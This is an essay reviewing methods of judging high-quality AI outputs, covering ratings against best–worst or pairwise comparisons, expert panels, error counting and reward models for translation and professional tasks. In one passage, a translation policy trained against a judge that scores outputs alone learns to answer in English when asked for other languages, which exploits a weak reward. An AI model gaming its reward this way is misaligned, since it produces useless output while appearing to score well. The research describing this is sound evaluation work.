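The true sentiment of a term is unknown, so the researchers measured reproducibility. They randomly split the annotations in half, ranked the terms using each half, and correlated the two rankings. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst choices reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

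That saving disappears if we count readings instead of annotations. Ratings needed ten annotations per term in each half, or ten readings. Best–worst choices needed only three annotations per term, but each covered four terms, so they took twelve readings. This roughly agrees with the earlier calculation, in which ratings made slightly better use of reading time as long as few items reached the top score. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but it would determine the budget for ten-page reports.

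Ratings were much less reliable than best–worst choices for some kinds of phrase. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", split-half reliability was 0.79 with best–worst choices and 0.17 with ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad attribute this to linguistic complexity. Another likely reason is that these phrases are all mildly positive, and people have difficulty ordering similar items on a rating scale. They have the same difficulty with strong outputs, which are also close in quality.

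In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had four models summarise the same 100 articles from each of two news collections. Three workers then judged how faithful each summary was to its article, using ratings or best–worst choices. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best–worst choice in which workers also indicated how large the difference was between the best and worst summaries.

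In the table below, "agreement" is Krippendorff's alpha for individual summaries, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. "Reliability" is the split-half correlation for the four models' average scores.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, agreement | CNN/DailyMail, reliability | XSum, agreement | XSum, reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
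| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best–worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best–worst with strength | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The XSum summaries varied widely in quality, and all four methods ranked the models reliably. On CNN/DailyMail, many summaries got a 4 or a 5, and the models' average ratings lay within 0.16 points of one another. Ratings were unreliable on this dataset, but best–worst choices remained reliable. A finer rating scale helped only a little. Adding the strength of each preference nearly doubled the agreement on individual summaries, which supports collecting it alongside the choice.

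The ceiling probably wasn't the only cause, since ratings on CNN/DailyMail averaged about 3.9, well below the top of the scale. Workers also used different parts of the scale. The ranges of two workers' ratings overlapped by 67% on average for CNN/DailyMail, compared with 88% for XSum. Obvious failures seem to have led workers to use more of the scale, and without them, differences in leniency reduced reliability more. The reliability figures are rough because each is a correlation across only four models.

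One experiment favoured rating scales over best–worst choices. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had 40 workers per method judge replies from three chatbots in 50 conversations. In one method, workers saw a human reply with a fixed score of 100 and scored the chatbots' replies relative to it, from 0 to 999. For coherence, consistency between workers was 0.92 with this anchored scale, 0.83 with a six-point scale and 0.80 with best–worst choices.

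The human reply served as the kind of strong anchor that a developer needs to measure excellence, but workers may have agreed partly because they all saw the same number, 100. Ratings of coherence and readability correlated with each other at 0.79 on the anchored scale and at 0.10 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers stayed close to the anchor on both questions.

The format also matters less when many people judge each item. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019), 389 people judged the attractiveness of 30 faces using both a nine-point scale and best–worst choices. Averaged over everyone, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. For a single person, best–worst scores were clearly better at predicting how that person later ranked the faces in groups of three. A developer with hundreds of votes per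 output could therefore use either format, but training data usually has between one and five votes per output.

The later ranking task resembled best–worst choice more than rating, so it favoured the best–worst scores. To address this, Burton and colleagues ran a second study in which they randomly assigned each of 332 people to one method and had them repeat it several days later. Best–worst choices were again more reliable. However, people in the rating group rated each face once, while those in the best–worst group saw each face in five sets, so some of the advantage may come from seeing each face more often.

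The same caution applies to *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026). Participants ordered ten life values, such as security and tradition, either by ranking the whole list or by making best–worst choices. They reproduced their own order more reliably with best–worst choices, even when only minutes separated the two attempts. But they placed each value only once when ranking, and saw it six times in the best–worst task.

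Repeated best–worst choices can produce a very stable ranking if the developer can pay for them. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) found an iterated version robust but too expensive for large collections, so they looked for a cheaper rating method that came close to its results.

### Translators judging similar systems

Most of these studies used crowd workers, but Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) used 18 professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The researchers chose five pairs of translation systems of similar quality for each of two language directions. The translators judged news passages in three ways.

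- In separate error marking, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with a category and a severity, from which the researchers calculated a score.
- In side-by-side error marking, they did the same with two translations in view.
- In plain ranking, they saw two translations and said which was better or much better, or that they were about the same.

The same three translators judged each passage in all three ways, so differences between translators don't affect the comparison. The researchers measured how much the translators agreed on which translation was better, again with Krippendorff's alpha.

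| Language direction | Separate error marking | Side-by-side error marking | Plain ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low throughout, even among professionals. Plain ranking barely improved agreement over marking errors separately, and only side-by-side marking in German made a large difference. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes translators' reasons explicit, whereas plain ranking requires them to weigh accuracy against style in their heads.

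Side-by-side marking had a much larger effect on consistency. When two translations contained the same error, a translator working on them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. For Chinese to English, translators marked shared errors consistently 26.8% of the time when they worked separately and 67.5% when they worked side by side. For English to German, the rate rose from 45.1% to 78.7%. Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that translators never saw together, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese to English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English to German. Song and colleagues think the comparisons may have sharpened translators' standards in general.

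Translators may also have become more consistent with practice, since they gave the separate marks in 2023 and the side-by-side marks in 2024. This could explain some of the gain in pairs they never saw together, but practice alone would not easily explain the much larger gain in pairs they did see together.

The researchers estimate that plain ranking costs about a third less than separate error marking. It put the same system first as the other methods did in all five Chinese-to-English pairs and in four of the five English-to-German pairs. In the remaining pair, both kinds of error marking favoured one system, while plain ranking slightly favoured the other, by a margin that could be due to chance. When ranking that pair, translators called 37% of the comparisons a tie. Song and colleagues conclude that plain ranking is poor at detecting subtle differences, because its scale is coarse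 and it doesn't require anyone to look for errors.

Their results for individual pairs are more mixed. In two of the Chinese-to-English pairs, plain ranking produced a clear winner where separate error marking showed no significant difference. One German pair compared GPT-4 with a human translator, the closest of the comparisons to a test of excellent outputs. Plain ranking and separate error marking both favoured the human, but side-by-side marking showed no significant difference. Translators may notice qualities such as rhythm, which they can reward in a ranking but not in a list of errors.

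### The same annotators, first rating and then choosing

For HelpSteer2-Preference, a data set for training reward models, Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each of two chatbot responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, then choose the better one and say by how much. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in ratings. But the same people gave both within one task, and someone who has just given a 4 and a 3 has an obvious reason to prefer the 4. The correlation would probably have been lower if separate groups had rated and compared the responses. The choices still added information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the equally rated pairs.

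Annotators often disagreed about the direction or strength of a preference. Their raw agreement was 0.489 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar votes for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those votes were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. It rose to 0.878 when they dropped another 22% of pairs, where the average preference rounded to zero.

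Removing disagreements is bound to increase agreement, so these higher figures don't mean that the judges were more reliable than 0.489 suggests. Dropping these pairs also discards some evidence about what separates strong responses, as Meta's filtering for Llama 3 does. Some of the pairs were surely real ties, but three votes are too few to tell which.

Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of this gap came from "slightly better" votes, at 18.5% against 14.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. Helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, 39.3% to 33.9%, which fits the second explanation. But annotators saw both responses when they rated them, so reading order could have affected the ratings too. Randomising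 the order would have distinguished between the two explanations.

A bias of a few points matters most for weak preferences, which are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, participants judged 75 pairs of responses again in a second session and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% if they had first called one response much better, but 58.6% if they had called it slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The 58.6% figure is based on only 29 pairs, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

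The researchers responded by testing reward models only on the "much better" pairs. This gives a cleaner test, but a model could pass it even if it can't tell which of two good responses is better. The alternative is to keep the slight preferences and collect more votes on each, which costs more but preserves the evidence about close pairs.

### Agreement and accuracy

None of these experiments had both known answers and excellent outputs. Shah and colleagues could check their participants' answers, but the items were circles, distances and piano notes. The studies of generated text measured agreement, and most of their items came from the whole range of quality or from models that are weak by today's standards. The CNN/DailyMail summaries and some of the translations are closer to the top of the scale, but nobody knows their true order.

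In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by setting the intended order of the answers' quality in advance. They had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level specified the required degree of qualities such as analytical depth, precision and completeness. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. On half of their tasks, they scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts, and on the other half they compared three answers in pairs.

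Lawyers picked the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. With rubrics, the higher-level answer scored better only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. When the researchers pooled all judgements on a task, the resulting order correlated with the intended one at 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The 0.908 can make individual lawyers look more accurate than they were, because pooling many slightly accurate votes produces an almost perfect order. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric scoring took 4.7 minutes. Each task needed three comparisons or three rubric scorings, so comparing was faster even though every comparison involved two documents.

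The rubrics did poorly because of their individual criteria, most of which evidently didn't measure what distinguished the levels. When Yang and colleagues checked each criterion separately, answers from different levels got the same number of points about three quarters of the time. Score saturation doesn't explain the result, because total scores were spread across the whole range. Other rubrics might have done better.

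In the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who simply preferred longer answers would have seemed to judge quality well. To test whether length explained the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge 300 of their pairs again. The researchers kept each excellent answer but replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent one.

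| Comparison | Excellent answer wins, original lengths | Excellent answer wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

When the lengths were reversed, the lawyers preferred the supposedly weaker answer more often than not. Before that test, they had matched the majority of their colleagues in 66.2% of cases, and removing any one lawyer had hardly changed the result. This agreement didn't show that their judgements were sound, because people who share a preference for long answers will agree with one another whether or not those answers are better.

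The lawyers may have been right. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved in substance as well as length. If so, the labels "good" and "intermediate" no longer described them. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the original advantage over 50% was associated with length, assuming that adding length helps an answer as much as cutting length hurts it. On that assumption, excellent answers would beat good ones of equal length only about 55% of the time. By the earlier calculation, detecting a preference that small takes about 780 comparisons.

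## Experts and readers judging outputs that are already good

Researchers can use published translations, medical advice and professional reports to study strong outputs without telling a model to write some of them badly, but nobody knows the true ranking of these texts by quality.

### Two translations of the same novel

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 avid readers judge two English versions of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. One was the published professional translation. The other came from a pipeline of AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that translated, reviewed and revised the text. Each reader judged two books, and each book had two readers.

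Readers read about 8,000 words of one version and rated it from 1 to 5 on four questions. They did the same with the other version and then compared the two excerpts. At least a day later, they reread the text in passages of about 300 words, with both versions side by side. They highlighted good and poor wording, picked a version and explained why.

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if readers had no real preference.

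| Question | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: acceptable as a published translation | human version has 4.0 times the odds of a higher rating | 0.007 |
| Rating: smoothness | human version has 4.3 times the odds | 0.003 |
| Rating: support for immersion | favours human | 0.08 |
| Rating: willingness to keep reading | 66% of human and 54% of AI versions get a 4 or 5 | 0.12 |
| Excerpts: better dialogue | human 17, AI 9, ties 4 | 0.11 |
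| Excerpts: better word choice | human 18, AI 10, ties 2 | 0.13 |
| Excerpts: which version to continue | human 19, AI 11 | 0.15 |
| Passages: preferred version | human 522, AI 250 | 0.006 |

Two of the four ratings clearly separated the versions, but the overall comparison of excerpts did not. One reason is that there were only 30 comparisons. By the earlier formula, a developer would need about 110 to detect a preference of 63% (19 out of 30). The format may also have mattered, since ratings, unlike a simple preference, record how large a difference is.

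The ratings and the overall choice differed in what readers were asked, as well as in format. The rating closest in meaning to the overall choice, willingness to keep reading, was nearly as inconclusive. Readers may have agreed more about smoothness than about which book they wanted to finish. Readers never compared the versions for smoothness, so the study can't show whether the format or the question made the difference. The ratings also weren't fully separate judgements, because every reader had already read one version when rating the other.

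The passage comparisons gave a clear result mainly because there were 772 of them. Readers preferred the human version in 68% of passages, only slightly more often than in the excerpt comparisons (63%). The p-value of 0.006 allows for the fact that these judgements come from only 15 readers and 15 books. Preferences also varied widely between books. Readers preferred the AI version in 4% of passages from one novel and 88% from another, where both readers favoured it.

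The AI translations were also more uneven within a book. Readers highlighted at least 100 words per 1,000 as poor in 42% of the AI passages, compared with 12% of the human ones. Someone choosing between whole excerpts has to decide how much a few bad pages matter, and people evidently differ on this. The two readers of a book chose the same excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. They agreed on 63.7% of passages, and on 79.5% of those where both saw a large difference. Two people who each favoured the human version 68% of the time, but chose independently, would agree on 56%, so the readers agreed on individual passages only modestly more often than chance.

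Readers could not reliably identify the AI version. They picked it out in 17 of 30 pairs, and 8 of the 20 guesses they called very or extremely confident were wrong. Some relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it overuses dashes or avoids swearing. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they preferred the version they thought was human. They may have liked a text because they thought a person wrote it, or assumed a person wrote it because they liked it. In the first case, some of the votes reflected guesses about authorship.

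Three automatic metrics all scored the AI translations higher than the human ones, and their scores correlated weakly and negatively with readers' choices. One of them, LiTransProQA, uses a language model as the judge and gave the AI passages an average of 0.996 and the human ones 0.920. The translation pipeline had used a modified version of this metric to decide which passages to revise, which probably accounts for part of the AI passages' high score. It can't explain their higher scores on the other two metrics, which the pipeline didn't use.

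Human and AI versions may be closely matched only in English. In a small follow-up, five readers compared human and AI translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five identified the AI version.

### The ceiling on error counting

Professional evaluators of translation often count errors instead of asking for an overall impression. The usual scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) traces to European research projects between 2012 and 2018. Evaluators mark errors by category and severity, as Song and colleagues' translators did. One version of the score is

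$$\text{score} = -\frac{25\,n_{\text{non-translation}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}}}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

where each $n$ is a count of errors and "non-translation" is the most heavily penalised category.

A translation gets the best possible score, zero, when the evaluator marks nothing in it as wrong, so a flat translation with no errors scores the same as a beautiful one. Counting errors in the notices about the water would likewise penalise A for the wrong day but give C and D the same perfect score.

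The scoring can even rank the better translation lower. Suppose the translator of a five-sentence paragraph deliberately drops a phrase because the sentence reads better without it. If the evaluator marks a major omission, the paragraph scores −1 and ranks below the flat version. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) reports that professional translators raised this objection, saying that in literary work they sometimes omit things or shift the meaning slightly for the sake of expression.

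Good translations were already scoring close to perfect in 2020. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists scores from a competition that year as penalties, from 0 for perfect to 25 for worst. For English to German, three human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. Even a perfect translation would score only 0.75 points better than the best of these.

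Zhang and colleagues tested how well error counting works when translations are already good. They collected 188 paragraphs from published books in four language pairs, along with published human translations and the outputs of nine translation systems. Students counted errors, rated each translation from 0 to 6, and made best–worst choices on a sample. Professional translators also rated a sample. The researchers measured how often each method ranked the human translation above the machine ones.

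| Judges and method | Human ahead of the strongest systems | Human ahead of the weaker systems |
|---|---|---|
| Students, error counting | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| Students, ratings | 42.5% | 87.3% |
| Students, best–worst choices | 82.1% | – |
| Professionals, ratings | 94.4% | – |

Counting errors worked well when one of the translations being compared had many of them. When the comparison was with the strongest systems, such as GPT-4o and DeepL, counting errors ranked the human translation first less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues report that 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations were "error-free" but weaker than the human ones in wording or overall style.

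The same students did much better with best–worst choices, so many of them could see a difference that their error counts and ratings didn't record. Part of this gap comes from ties, which count against the human translation in these figures. Ties are likely when several good translations are rated on a seven-point scale or contain no errors, but best–worst choices don't allow ties. This advantage is still useful, because ties are also a problem for a developer who wants to find the best output.

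The test also assumes that the published translation is better. Professionals judged it better almost every time, but the novel whose AI version won 88% of passages shows that the assumption can be wrong. The samples were small, with four students doing most of the work, one for each language pair, and only four professionals taking part.

Error counting can capture some differences in style, since evaluators can mark an awkward phrase as a fluency or style error. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, used an automated version of MQM to study what happens when a language model revises its own literary translations. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the overall score rose by 3.6 points out of 100. Fluency improved by 2.6 points and style and terminology by 1.2, while accuracy fell by 0.2. When human evaluators compared the versions directly, 98% of their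 preferences on fluency went to the revised version, but their preferences on accuracy were mixed.

Error counts can therefore detect polishing if the original is rough enough, but they are less informative when the original is strong. GPT-5.2's translations started at 90.0 points, and after four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, the model had changed about 30% of the words and gained 2.0 points. Many of those changes must have replaced error-free wording with other error-free wording, and the score can't show whether they made the text better or worse.

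### Can physicians still improve the answers?

An expert who can improve an output must know something about quality that the output doesn't yet reflect. OpenAI used this idea to test answers on HealthBench, its rubric-based medical benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians' edits could raise the scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not of answers from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The newer models' unedited answers outscored the physicians' work, and answers that physicians wrote without help from a model scored lowest.

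This result shows that physicians could no longer raise the score, but they may still have been able to improve the answer. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. But a rubric gives points only for what its criteria mention. A physician who cuts a distracting paragraph or puts the urgent advice first may help the patient but gain no points, or lose points if the paragraph met a criterion.

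Later work shows that strong models still leave out things physicians know, at least in difficult cases. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had practising clinicians write five hard scenarios, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric based on that answer. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion for style but only 32% to 42% of the 108 criteria the clinicians considered critical. All three models missed the same 55 critical criteria. In one case, none of them linked a patient's kidney injury to the combination of three drugs that had caused it.

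The HealthBench result doesn't mean that medical expertise has stopped being useful as feedback, because a clinician who edited these answers could have added the missing points. But the five scenarios are weak evidence about ordinary medical questions. Ismail and colleagues kept only tasks on which the models averaged below 60%, and one scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 shared failures. Without that scenario, all three models missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria (31%).

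Ismail and colleagues also argue, without having tested it, that judges making preference comparisons would probably have missed these omissions because all the answers were fluent and plausible. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Judges using a rubric that names the decisive point will notice when it is missing, even if they would otherwise have overlooked it. When comparing answers, they can also reward a strength that no criterion mentions.

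### Professional work, compared for an hour at a time

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, contains the most thorough expert comparisons of this kind. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as a sales forecast or a legal memo, along with the finished work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's version with a model's, without being told which was which, and wrote down their reasons. The main results cover 220 tasks, and comparisons took more than an hour on average.

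The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks it had lost. The experts rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time and better than the professional's 23% of the time. That leaves roughly 48% for the remaining category, "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the professional's was stronger.

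By these figures, an expert who objected only to unusable work would have reported fewer than a third of GPT-5's losses. The largest group of losses would have produced no feedback, even though an expert in the field had looked at both versions and preferred the other one to GPT-5's.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and experts made independent mistakes, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. But mistakes are not always independent. The lawyers, for example, seemed to share a preference for longer outputs.

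Here too, experts may have rewarded attractive formatting, which plain text can't have. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons for plain text, but 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks differ from the others in occupation and type, so the content may have been harder for the model. An experiment that gave experts the same content with plain and polished formatting would show whether formatting affects their judgments.

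Models have since outperformed the professionals on this test by a wide margin. A *GDPval* poster for a 2026 conference reported that the best model won or tied about 74% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

As a result, the professionals' work has become a weak baseline. A comparison that the model wins 85% of the time, counting ties as wins, carries about half as much information as an even match. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, which compares models with one another and rates them using Elo, the chess rating system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported these ratings instead of a win rate against professionals.

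According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version of the test placed human experts at roughly 1,000 points and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. On the usual Elo scale, the model would win about 99% of comparisons, so human work could no longer help rank the leading models. The rating may exaggerate the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 962, slightly below the experts, despite winning or tying 67.3% of comparisons on the original test. The two tests differ in how models do the tasks and in who judges them. GDPval-AA's first version used a single AI model as its judge, while the current one uses a panel, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

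Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* for autumn 2026 has three models nearly tied at the top: Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866, Muse Wonder at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. The 9-point gap between the top two corresponds to the leader winning 51.3% of comparisons. Detecting a preference that small would take about 12,000 comparisons, and the test has only 220 tasks.

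### When judges can no longer tell outputs apart

Public votes show a similar convergence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 Elo points of one another on Arena. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer the highest-rated of the four to the lowest 53% of the time. The models may be about equally good, or voters may be unable to see the difference on the requests they happen to make. More votes of the same kind would make the 53% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

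When judges show no clear preference between outputs, a developer can check whether the outputs differ by changing the judges or the conditions. If a clear preference then appears, the outputs did differ and the original judges missed it.

Expertise made the largest difference in these studies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, students rated human translations an average of 0.4 points above GPT-4o's on the 0-to-6 scale, while professional translators rated them 1.8 points above. The professionals may have noticed more in the text. They may also have recognised the literal style of machine translation and marked it down, in which case their ratings partly reflected the translations' origin.

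Shorter passages give a developer many more judgements for each text, and readers agree on them more often than on whole excerpts. They are also easier to compare, because both versions fit on the screen and readers don't have to remember earlier pages. But Ferstler and colleagues' readers had already read the full excerpts when they judged the passages, so familiarity may have helped too. Passages also can't reveal faults that build up slowly, such as a narrator whose voice drifts over several chapters. A model trained only on passage comparisons might therefore write poor books even if its paragraphs are excellent.

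The evidence for giving judges more time is weak. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison but agreed only slightly more often than the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who typically took under two minutes. The tasks and measures of agreement differ too much to show whether the extra time helped, and neither study gave some judges more time than others on the same pairs. Judges do need enough time to check the work, for example to open a spreadsheet and look for wrong formulas.

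Written reasons may help judges notice more. Side-by-side error marking, which requires translators to point to specific words, increased agreement in Song and colleagues' German comparisons. Ferstler and colleagues' readers preferred the version with the better balance of good and poor highlights in 91.5% of judgements without a tie. This doesn't prove that highlighting improved their choices, because people are unlikely to prefer a text they have just marked as worse.

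Reasons are more clearly useful to the developer. Readers criticised the AI translation's sentence structure in 15 of 30 readings, which suggests a problem to fix even though the overall vote was inconclusive. Reasons also help identify votes that deserve less weight. One reader preferred the human translation but guessed that it was the AI version because of its dashes, and a developer who saw only the guess could not have known why.

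## Reward models and automated judges: scoring alone and comparing

Experts like GDPval's can't supply many thousands of judgements for a training run, so developers use reward models and automated judges. Like people, these can score each output alone or compare several. Scoring each output alone costs less, but automated judges that work this way often give good and excellent outputs the same score.

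### How an automated judge arrives at a score

To score an output with an automated judge, a developer prompts a language model with the request, the output, instructions and a scale, such as 1 to 10. The model usually writes a short assessment and then a score. It can choose only among the steps on the scale, so two outputs often get the same score. A reward model returns a number with many decimals, so exact ties are rare, even between outputs of equal quality.

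When nothing looks wrong, a score given in isolation tends towards the maximum. Suppose a judge reads notice C, the single correct sentence about the water, alone. The notice does what the manager asked and contains no mistakes, so the judge gives it 10. Notice D, which includes advice about filling a jug, also gets 10. The judge has no particular reason to realize that C lacks this advice until it sees a notice that includes it.

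### Scoring translations alone and in groups

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, measured how much this matters for translation. They had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, judge translations from seven test sets. In one condition the judge scored each translation alone. In the other it read all the candidates for a passage together (usually two to four), compared them in writing, ranked them and then scored each one. The table shows the share of translations that received the top score, from the lowest of the seven sets to the highest.

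| Judge | Scoring alone | Scoring the group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

Some of those top scores were surely deserved, since human ratings of these translations also bunched near the ceiling. The bunching was strong enough that the researchers made sure each human-rated group included its best-rated and worst-rated candidates. Giving fewer top scores is an improvement only if the judge now ranks the translations correctly.

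Yang and colleagues measured the share of pairs on which the judge's order agreed with the reference ranking. A tie counted as correct only if the reference also had a tie. Five of the sets had human ratings. A sixth, harder set contained idioms, slang and technical terms, and paired an expert's translation with the best of four translations from a weak model. They also trained small judges for each format, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. GRRM is the small judge that scores groups.

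| Judge | Format | Five human-rated sets | Hard set | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | alone | 57.2% | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | group | 66.4% | 88.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | alone | 52.6% | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | group | 64.9% | 81.8% | 67.7% |
| Small judge | alone | 50.6% | 38.4% | 48.6% |
| GRRM | group | 62.5% | 73.9% | 64.4% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | alone | 62.8% | 58.8% | 62.1% |

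Reading the candidates together helped every judge, especially on the hard set. A mistranslated idiom can read well by itself, but it stands out beside a correct translation of the idiom.

Part of the jump on the hard set comes from how the test treats ties. One translation in each pair is better by design, so a judge that gives both full marks gets no credit. A judge that tied 40% of the pairs and ranked 85% of the others correctly would score only 51%, even though its rankings would be far better than guessing. Giving no credit for ties is still reasonable for group-relative training, since two outputs with the same reward don't train the policy to prefer either.

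The Bradley–Terry model scores every translation alone, yet on the five human-rated sets it matched GRRM and beat Gemini scoring alone by more than five points. It had learned from pairs, and its decimal scores rarely tie. Scoring alone is therefore only part of the problem. A judge that gives whole-number scores with nothing to compare against loses much more than a reward model does. But on the hard set, where the judge had to work out what an idiom meant, GRRM was 15 points ahead of the Bradley–Terry model.

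### Training a translator on each signal

Yang and colleagues then trained a small translation model with a group-relative method, using these signals as rewards. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the resulting translations, with a human translation for reference. BLEURT, shown in the table, is an older automatic measure of how close a translation is to a human one.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages | Hard set, Chinese to English | Hard set, English to Chinese |
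|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Small judge, scoring alone | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

The score of 8.2 arose because the policy had learned to answer in English when asked for German or Spanish, and the judge that scored each output alone didn't penalise this enough. The Bradley–Terry model had the same weakness to a lesser degree. This failure resembles that of the proxy that ranks the worst 1% of outputs highest, and it has little to do with telling good translations from excellent ones. GRRM probably avoided it because an English answer is conspicuous next to a German one.

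Translations into English are a cleaner test because the policy gains nothing there by answering in English. On these, GRRM's advantage over the two other trained reward models shrinks to about one point on ordinary passages and two to three on hard ones. This is a more realistic estimate of what group judging adds for strong outputs, though it comes from a single automated evaluator. The small judge that scored alone also gave rewards close to the maximum early in training, which left little room to reward further improvement, while GRRM's rewards kept rising slowly.

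Other checks support the gain on hard passages. GPT-5.6 Luna compared translations from a version of the GRRM-trained model and from SeedX-PPO, a specialised translation model of similar size. It preferred the GRRM-trained model's translation in 56% of passages and SeedX-PPO's in 40%. The researchers also took 1,414 translation difficulties from comments by human experts and had DeepSeek-v4-Pro check whether the model's reasoning handled them properly. The share handled properly rose from 47% before GRRM training to 60% after.

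### When tiny gaps become large updates

Group-relative training learns nothing when a judge gives every output in a group the same whole-number score. When a reward model gives decimal scores, training can instead give too much weight to the smallest differences. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this second problem in models that generate images.

The trouble comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. As a made-up example, suppose a reward model scores four images in a group.

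| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with clear gaps | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Advantages | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Near-identical scores | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Advantages | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| The same four with small errors | 3.12 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Advantages | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

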